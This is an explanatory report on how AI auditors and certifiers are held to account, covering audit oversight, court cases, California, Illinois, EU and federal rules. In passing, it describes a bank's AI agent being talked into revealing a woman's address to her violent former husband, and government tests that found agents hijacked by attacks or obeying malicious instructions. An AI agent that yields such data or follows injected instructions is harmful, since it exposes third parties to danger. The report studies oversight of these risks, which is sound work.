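Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to show whether an organisation was accountable. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or a professional association. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, though the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still expose waste that parliament then punishes. But if a bad answer can't lead to any consequences, the actor is only supplying information.

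Publishing an audit report doesn't make a certifier accountable, because no particular body has to read the report and respond. Consulting the public about a standard doesn't either, because consultation happens before a decision and accountability comes after it. Bovens does allow for self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. But these can be fragile, since our firm can let its certificate lapse and stop answering its certifier's questions if it dislikes them.

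| Party | To whom it must explain itself | Who can judge it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firm | The certifier, and the bank if their contract requires it | The certifier, the bank, regulators and courts | Loss of the certificate or the contract; fines or damages |
| Auditor | The certification body | The certification body, and a professional body if the auditor belongs to one | Loss of work or of a licence |
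| Certification body | Its accreditation body, if it has one | The accreditation body and courts | Loss of accreditation; damages |
| Accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies, and in some countries the government | The same bodies | Loss of recognition |
| Scheme owner | Its members or shareholders | Buyers, who can stop asking for the certificate | Loss of income |

Suppose a customer of the bank once sent money to a friend, and the payment record includes the friend's new address. The friend's violent former husband persuades the bank's AI agent to reveal it. She banks elsewhere, so she has no contract with the bank, our firm or the certifier, and she is not in the table. She may have a claim against the bank under data-protection law, and she can report the leak to the regulator. But a regulator investigating the bank has no particular reason to ask why the certifier passed the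 agent, and nobody in the certification chain has to justify that decision to her.

### Complaints, appeals and suspension

Someone who thinks a certificate is wrong could start by writing to the certifier. ISO's general rules for certifying management systems require every certifier to have a process for complaints, which anyone can make, and another for appeals, which firms use to challenge decisions about their own certificates. The people who decide an appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the original decision. If a complaint is about a certified firm, the certifier has to consider whether the firm's management system is working and pass the complaint on to the firm. It should tell the complainant when it has finished, if it can. The certifier, the firm and the complainant decide together how much to make public.

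These rules would get her a reply, but perhaps not to the question she cares about. If our firm logged the leak, investigated it and changed its procedures, the certifier could properly conclude that the management system had worked. The certifier has no duty to decide whether she deserves compensation.

The process also favours leniency, because a certifier that wants to avoid disputes has less to fear from being too generous than from being too strict. Our firm can appeal against an unfair suspension, but if the certifier unfairly leaves the certificate in place, the woman can only complain about the certifier, not appeal against the decision.

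The certifier must suspend a certificate when the firm's management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or when the firm won't allow the regular surveillance audits. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. In most cases the suspension should last no more than six months, and a firm that hasn't fixed the problem by then loses all or part of its certification. Suspension protects later buyers who check the register, but it doesn't remedy a leak that has already happened.

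If the certifier handles the complaint badly, the accreditation body can investigate, though it usually expects the complainant to go to the certifier first. Accreditation bodies inspect a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work, and they can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. That threat is serious for a certifier whose clients need accredited certificates, but it doesn't apply to one that never sought accreditation.

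Accreditation has stronger public backing in Europe than in the United States. Under EU law, each member state has a single national accreditation body, which the state must monitor and which may not compete with other accreditation bodies or operate for profit. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies compete, so a certifier that finds one too demanding may be able to try another. In both places, accreditation bodies mostly examine how the certifier works. They do not normally check its conclusion by attacking our firm's agent themselves.

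### Enron and the auditor of auditors

American accountancy relied on similar supervision until 2002. Large audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and the profession disciplined its own members. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts, and in 2000 alone had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by its rival Deloitte.

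A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had never worked on the Enron account, had lost their jobs.

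Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The federal markets regulator supervises the PCAOB, a non-profit funded mainly by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Anyone who audits an American listed company must register with the PCAOB. It sets auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or ban auditors. It is a proper forum by Bovens's definition, because auditors must answer its questions and may face serious consequences.

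Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors stricter. Because a few foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. His 2016 study found that auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

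The PCAOB found that in about 46 per cent of the audits it examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but these failures came more than twenty years after Enron. By law, the board cannot publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm addresses them within a year. Inspectors can also be corrupted. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, some of them from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG.

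An equivalent board for AI auditors could inspect the auditors of our firm's agent and repeat their tests on a stored copy of it, which would be a better check than reading the paperwork. But politicians could abolish the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the markets regulator, although the final law kept the PCAOB in place. And if only five firms can audit the largest developers, they will know that the board would hesitate to ban any of them.

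An oversight board also doesn't compensate the people harmed. It could fine the auditor that passed our firm's agent, as the Federal Trade Commission made TRUSTe pay for its missed reviews, but the woman whose address leaked would get none of that money.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known attempt to make a certifier pay concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To save money, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. By the time French authorities discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants, and the company was insolvent. A court later sent its founder to prison for fraud, but he couldn't compensate all those women either.

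TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had certified PIP's quality system. EU law required this before PIP could sell its implants, so the certificate was not voluntary. Otherwise, the arrangement closely resembled the one in ISO/IEC 42001. PIP chose and paid the certifier, which examined how the company designed, made and checked its products. It did not certify that each implant contained the right silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. During that period it did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested.

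Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law had required of the certifier.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice held in case C-219/15 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. But once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but whether they could claim damages when the certifier failed depended on national law.

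Under these rules, a certifier's liability depends heavily on what it notices. A certifier that reads the invoices may find a discrepancy that obliges it to investigate, so it may be able to avoid liability by never asking for them. The EU has since closed part of this gap for medical devices. Its 2017 regulation requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

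National courts then reached different conclusions. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any warning of the fraud. But in another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which in 2021 found the certifier negligent and liable to many of the women. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too. That defence has some merit, because PIP hid the industrial silicone from visitors, but detecting this kind of concealment is one of the main reasons for sending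 an auditor.

The women sued the certifier because it was the only party in the chain that still had money. The same could easily happen in AI, where a start-up may go bankrupt after one serious failure. An injured person would then depend on the certifier's insurance, which may not cover harm caused by a product.

### Seals of approval in American and English courts

In the 1960s a Californian named Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. She slipped on a vinyl floor, blamed the shoes and sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeal court let her case go forward.

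The court reasoned that Hearst had presented itself as an independent expert that had examined the shoes, and had lent its reputation to them to make money from advertising, knowing that shoppers would rely on the seal. Hearst therefore had to take reasonable care over what it told shoppers, even though Hanberry had no contract with it and had bought the shoes elsewhere. The court rejected her other argument, that Hearst should be liable for a defective shoe however careful it had been. It did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

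This suits voluntary certificates rather well, because a seal is meant to make strangers rely on it. A certifier that gives our firm a badge for its website has little basis for objecting when the public relies on it. But Hanberry had seen the seal and bought the shoes because of it, while the woman whose address leaked had never heard of the certificate. A claim that she relied on the certifier's word would therefore fail. She would need to argue instead that the certifier took on a task meant to protect people like her and did it carelessly.

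Courts are also more generous to injured people than to people who have only lost money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, with an exception for people the auditor specifically intended to influence. The bank's claim for £500,000 in wrongful refunds would be much stronger if the auditor had addressed its report to the bank than if the bank had only found a badge on a website.

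English cases show a similar pattern. In 1995 the House of Lords decided that a ship inspector's employer owed nothing to the owners of cargo lost when a damaged ship sank after the inspector let it sail. Three years later the Court of Appeal allowed a passenger injured in a light aircraft to sue the inspector who had certified it as fit to fly. When a refund agent fails, people usually lose money or privacy rather than suffer physical injury, so their claims would be of the weaker kind.

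A scheme could remove much of this uncertainty without waiting for a court ruling. Since 1999, English law has let two parties give a third person enforceable rights under their contract. In its contract with our firm, the certifier could promise up to £10,000 to anyone harmed because the auditor skipped a required test. Certifiers would charge more for such a promise, and the size of the increase would be a good indication of how much they trust their own audits.

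### SB 813 and the independent verification organisations

California's two laws deal with auditors before anything goes wrong. SB 813 creates a state designation, independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. Buyers should therefore be suspicious of any auditor who advertises the designation before the law takes effect.

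California's law does not require anyone to use an IVO. Our firm may develop, sell and run its agent there without one, whereas Illinois made yearly audits mandatory for major frontier developers in July, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

An auditor that wants the designation will have to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks, whether its staff are technically competent, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Independence here means that the IVO does not depend on the company for its operations or management and that the company can't control the IVO's conclusions.

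An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. California thus allows companies to pay their own auditors and bans only the most obvious abuse of that arrangement. The law doesn't stop our firm from choosing its IVO or dropping one that was too strict.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. An earlier draft also let the state act when a certified system caused significant harm, but the final list leaves this out. The omission is defensible because even a careful auditor will sometimes pass a system that later fails. However, repeated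 failures should lead the agency to examine the auditor's competence more closely.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, and any changes to its application. An IVO may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

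These redaction rules are sensible, but an IVO does not have to report how many systems it assessed, how many failed or how many later caused harm, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Without those figures, the legislature could not tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, even after ten years of reports.

The agency must publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. This protects the state more than the public. Companies will surely advertise that a "California-designated" organisation checked their product, and many customers will take that as approval by California. The law also requires working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

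### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

The second law is compulsory, but only for some audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" must be registered. These audits assess controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 audit probably falls outside this definition, so our firm's certifier may never need to register.

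Registered auditors will have to disclose the standards they use and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. Their reports must describe the limits of each audit, including gaps in evidence or access. This is close to the statement of access and trust that a good public record would contain. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, which is long enough for most lawsuits.

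Auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement. Nobody may join an audit of a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited is weaker than it was. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as it ends.

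Any person can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and an audit firm may not punish employees who do so. The woman whose address leaked could therefore report the auditor to the agency, if the audit was covered. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it does not have to do any of this or explain its decision to her. Before removing an auditor, it must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

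Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and the content of reports. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from having to follow two sets of rules, but an accountant and a software tester who make the same mistake will answer to different bodies, which may well disagree about how serious it was.

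In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would owe $50,000 a year, which a small specialist would struggle to pay.

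### The legal shield that California dropped

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early and very different draft of the bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have protected companies in court, but that protection shrank with each version.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
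|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, until evidence showed otherwise |
| January 2026 | Nothing |
| Signed law, September 2026 | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

One argument for a legal shield is that it gives companies a reason to join voluntary schemes, which they can otherwise ignore. McNerney's office presented legal protection as a developer's reward for meeting voluntary standards. A company that knows in advance what a court will accept can also plan and buy insurance more easily. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the draft for creating a predictable framework without heavy-handed regulation, but warned lawmakers to be careful about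 who would do the certifying. The final law lacks an obvious reward. By January 2026, TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed the earlier draft, was complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

An audit without any protection can even be used against the company that paid for it. Our firm's report might record that 14 of 1,000 attacks succeeded. If one of those attacks later makes the agent leak someone's details, the victim's lawyer will want to show the jury that result. Under the final rule, an audit is relevant whichever side it helps, so O'Neil's potential clients would still have reason to fear one.

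The argument against the shield is that it would have given developers and users less reason to be careful. The committee observed that the March 2025 defence protected anyone who used the certified system, as well as its developer. A company could buy certified software for self-driving cars, notice serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages for negligence from that company or the developer. Users would have had good reason not to look for dangers, since looking could only produce evidence that they knew about them. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, and the committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards.

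A coalition of technology and children's groups pointed out that the defence would have held even if the state was already trying to remove the certifier for breaking the rules. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn their living representing injured people in lawsuits, argued that courts can already consider a company's compliance with a good standard. The defence would make a difference mainly when the standard was bad or the company was careless despite its certificate.

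The disagreement depends partly on how much less careful certified companies would become, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 developers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and that certification cuts this to 5 per cent. Without a shield, ten developers get certified, and we should expect 9.5 accidents. With a shield, 80 get certified, and if they stay just as careful, the expected number falls to 6. The shield reduces accidents as long as the risk from a certified developer stays below about 9.4 per cent. But even if certified developers stay just as careful, they would cause four of the six expected accidents, and their victims could claim nothing unless the harm was intentional.

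A complete shield from liability could make sense only alongside some other source of compensation, such as a fund that certified companies pay into. The presumption in the May 2025 draft was a much smaller concession, because people suing for negligence normally have to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. California's final rule seems better than either, because a thorough audit can help a careful company but a court can still give little weight to a lax audit.

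### What the industry objected to

The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) set out the main objections to a state register. The alliance argued that AI auditing was too immature because it lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough qualified people. It also argued that the register, combined with another bill that would have required audits, would bypass the international bodies that normally write standards. The alliance preferred impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems.

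AI auditing is immature, as the objection says, and this is a good reason not to make every company buy an audit next year. But it is a poor reason to oppose a register, which is one way to supply the missing rules of conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew much the same conclusion from a similar industry letter. Impact assessments are also useful, but a company that assesses itself isn't accountable to outsiders unless someone else can question the result.

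TechNet's worry about a patchwork of state laws is more persuasive. Ohio was considering its own version of IVOs, and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. A firm that sells in 50 states could face several definitions of a good audit. SB 813 reduces this risk by directing the agency to align with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce had also objected that the seven-person commission then in the bill could not understand every industry that uses AI. The legislature later removed the commission.

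The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills to the end. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), although the alliance had listed it as a member a year earlier. A company that already pays for outside testing has less to lose from rules about testers.

### Should AI auditing become a profession?

Britain has moved more slowly. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying the people who assess AI, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It thought certifying or registering professionals was the most promising option, but that the field wasn't ready. It therefore planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the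 information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

California will have a register of AI auditors with legal force before there is an agreed description of a competent one. Britain wants to agree on the description first, but so far no auditor there can be removed from a register for ignoring it. The British approach is reasonable while methods change every few months, but it would be much less so if Britain still had only a voluntary code of ethics and no register in 2030.

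A profession would add a disciplinary body that doesn't depend on who hired the auditor. If our firm presses an auditor to drop a finding, an auditor who could lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse, and can give that reason without seeming difficult. Sanctions would also follow auditors from one employer to the next. At present, an auditor who leaves one certifier after a scandal can join another, and the bank would have no easy way to find out.

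Auditors seem to want more structure. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who work on AI audits, and only 1 per cent thought existing regulation was sufficient. The paper recommended formal evaluation of auditors, possibly leading to accreditation. It also recommended two practices that auditors don't learn by passing an examination: involving the people most likely to be harmed and taking account of reports of real incidents.

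Licensing could exclude people who are able to find faults in AI systems. Ordinary Twitter users discovered the bias in the site's photo-cropping tool, and they would not have passed an exam in audit procedure. AB 1405 avoids some of this problem by requiring an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, without requiring each member to hold a qualification. A sensible profession would let only licensed auditors sign certificates, but leave everyone free to test AI systems and publish what they find.

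A licence also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will stand up to clients. The partners who signed Enron's accounts were qualified accountants. Professional bodies tend to be better at punishing members who break a clear rule than members who are consistently too lenient with clients. An AI auditors' institute could easily expel someone who invented test results, but to catch lenient auditors it would have to repeat their tests, and someone would have to pay for that.

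## How does voluntary certification compare with other ways of assuring AI products?

Voluntary certification is usually better evidence than a company's own word, because someone outside the company has done the checking. Its main weakness compared with a legal requirement is that a careless company can choose not to apply. But the laws that require outside checks on AI cover fewer products than most people would guess. The EU will let companies assess the recruitment software they sell themselves, and Illinois will require audits only of the largest developers of the most capable models. A buyer who wants an independent assessment of an ordinary AI product will usually have to rely on a voluntary one.

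### Taking the company's word

Self-declaration is the cheapest and fastest kind of assurance, because the company already knows its product and can change its statement whenever the product changes. But it can let false claims through, as happened with Energy Star, the American appliance label. Until 2010 manufacturers largely reported their own energy figures, and the government didn't verify them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed an electric heater with a feather duster attached. Real companies then contacted two of the invented manufacturers, hoping to buy from them.

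Since 2011, a manufacturer that wants the label has needed a recognised laboratory to test its product and an independent certification body to review the results. Certifiers also retest a sample of products every year. The reform changed who checks the figures, but the label is still voluntary.

The auditors' trick also showed how often a worthless application succeeds. Buyers of AI certificates lack that figure, but an AI scheme could produce it by commissioning the same test on itself. The test would cost more because an invented agent has to work well enough for testers to talk to it, whereas the alarm clock needed only paperwork.

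A company's own claim is more useful when it is precise enough for someone to test and prove false, which a vague promise of "responsible AI" is not. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text.

### Checks by customers and accountants

A large customer can do its own inspection of an AI product. A bank buying an AI agent, for example, can send its security team, ask about the exact use it has in mind, and test the agent after connecting it to the bank's payment system. The team has no reason to be lenient, because the bank will suffer if the agent fails.

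Customer checks become wasteful when there are many customers. If 40 banks each spend £15,000 examining the same agent, they spend £600,000 in total, and our firm has to answer 40 questionnaires. A single £40,000 audit could check most of the same things. A small credit union can't afford its own inspection and probably couldn't persuade our firm to allow one. The banks also keep their findings to themselves, so one bank may discover a fault that another already knew about.

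Accountants' attestation reports avoid much of this duplication. For a SOC 2 report, our firm describes its system and states that its controls meet criteria set by the AICPA. The criteria always include security, and the firm can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions.

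The bank can therefore learn more from a Type 2 report than from a certificate. For example, the bank might read that the accountant checked 25 departing employees and found that two could still log in a week after leaving. One firm's SOC 2 report can have a page of exceptions while another's has none, which is why accountants object when companies advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

But the firm writes the description of the system, and it can leave out its suppliers' controls, including those of the developer whose language model it rents. The report also lists controls that the bank has to operate, which its purchasing department can easily overlook. The public usually doesn't see the report, because it is meant for customers who know enough to interpret it. An agent that often invents refund rules can also have a clean ordinary SOC 2 report.

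### Insurers, researchers and public ratings

An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. In 1894 fire insurers helped set up the laboratory that became UL because they needed to know which wiring was likely to cause fires in the buildings they insured. UL's mark now appears on electrical goods throughout the world. An AI insurer similarly asks our firm questions about the firm's agent, may test the agent, and then sets a price.

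The bank could learn something about the agent's risk by asking our firm what it pays for this cover. If the insurer charges £30,000 a year for cover that pays £1 million when the agent fails badly, it presumably puts the chance of such a failure below 3 per cent, because the premium must also pay for its staff and profit. However, insurers have few past AI failures from which to calculate a price, and some would rather avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and a blanket exclusion doesn't help buyers tell a good product from a bad one.

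Outside researchers can audit companies that haven't asked to be audited. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying people's gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first study hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The researchers hadn't chosen the companies at random, but public embarrassment is the most likely explanation for the difference.

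Researchers usually have only the access of an ordinary user, and nobody pays them to retest a product after every update. They also study what interests them, so they may never examine a dull product sold to insurance brokers.

Public ratings apply the same test to many products and can include companies that would never volunteer. They also change what companies work on, for better or worse. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing how cars fare when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, but four years later, when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well enough to earn the same rating. A leaderboard of AI agents would probably also lead companies to improve what it measured and neglect other things.

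### What EU law requires before a sale

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A company must assess such a system before selling it. The Act provides two procedures, which differ mainly in whether an outsider takes part.

Under internal control, the company checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the product complies, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

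Under the other procedure, a notified body examines the quality-management system and the documentation. Notified bodies are organisations that national authorities have approved to assess products, such as TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's breast implants. The notified body can access the training and testing data, run its own tests and, if other methods prove insufficient, examine the trained model. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits. The company normally chooses its notified body, so the auditee-pays model still applies.

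Article 43 of the Act assigns recruitment software to internal control, along with software that decides who gets a loan or a university place. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, and their makers can generally avoid this by following official European standards in full. AI that forms part of a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other uses.

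The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Internal control is still stronger than an ordinary self-declaration. The company has to keep its evidence for ten years, and inspectors can demand to see it. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. But inspectors mostly check products after they go on sale, and may never check some of them. When an employer sees a CE mark on recruitment software, the software company probably awarded the mark itself.

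### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a federal draft

Illinois went further than any other American state when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency rules for developers of frontier models, but Illinois also requires the large ones to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

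The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The extra duties on large developers begin at $500 million in revenue. In *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), MS Law Group expected the Act to take effect on 1 January 2027 and most of the practical duties to follow by 2028.

Large developers must publish and annually update a framework explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer can pass the audit by keeping unambitious promises, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The audit's great advantage is that developers can't opt out.

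The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft federal bill, would have auditors judge the promises as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would license IVOs. Companies are free to ignore California's designation of IVOs under SB 813, but the federal bill would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a licensed IVO within a year. The IVO would audit the developer every six months.

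The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report to CAISI. If a change in the model or new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to report this, and the developer would then have seven days to respond. This requirement comes close to making an audit's conclusions lapse when the product changes, and no current certification scheme for AI agents appears to go as far.

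CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, or if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. CAISI could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. But the developer would still hire the IVO, and an IVO with only a handful of possible clients can't easily stay independent of their industry.

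The bill defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Auditors would therefore have to set a requirement as well as check it, because they would need to decide how many scientific discoveries justify a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

The public would see the developer's framework and CAISI's summaries of findings across the industry, but not the individual audit reports. CAISI's mandate would end after three years, enough time for about five rounds of audits, unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also "federalize" state laws on AI model development, so it might replace Illinois's audits rather than add to them.

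Virginia is further behind. The state has told a legislative commission to recommend a way of licensing IVOs, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill.

### Government testers and the White House accord

Governments also test models themselves. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examine frontier models that developers give them voluntarily, often before release. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attack that worked about half the time could let an intruder take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The agencies can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no commercial certifier is likely to have, and they don't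 depend on fees from developers.

Government testers can have a stake in the results. In 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The result may be accurate, but CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so readers in other countries will reasonably want someone else to repeat the test.

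President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the order's 1 August deadline, but Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that weren't briefed would have to decide whether to join a process they couldn't read about.

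On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could harm smaller laboratories and encourage regulatory capture. Their argument is persuasive because a secret test, though it may well make a model safer, gives no assurance to outsiders who know neither the test nor the result.

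Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
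2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

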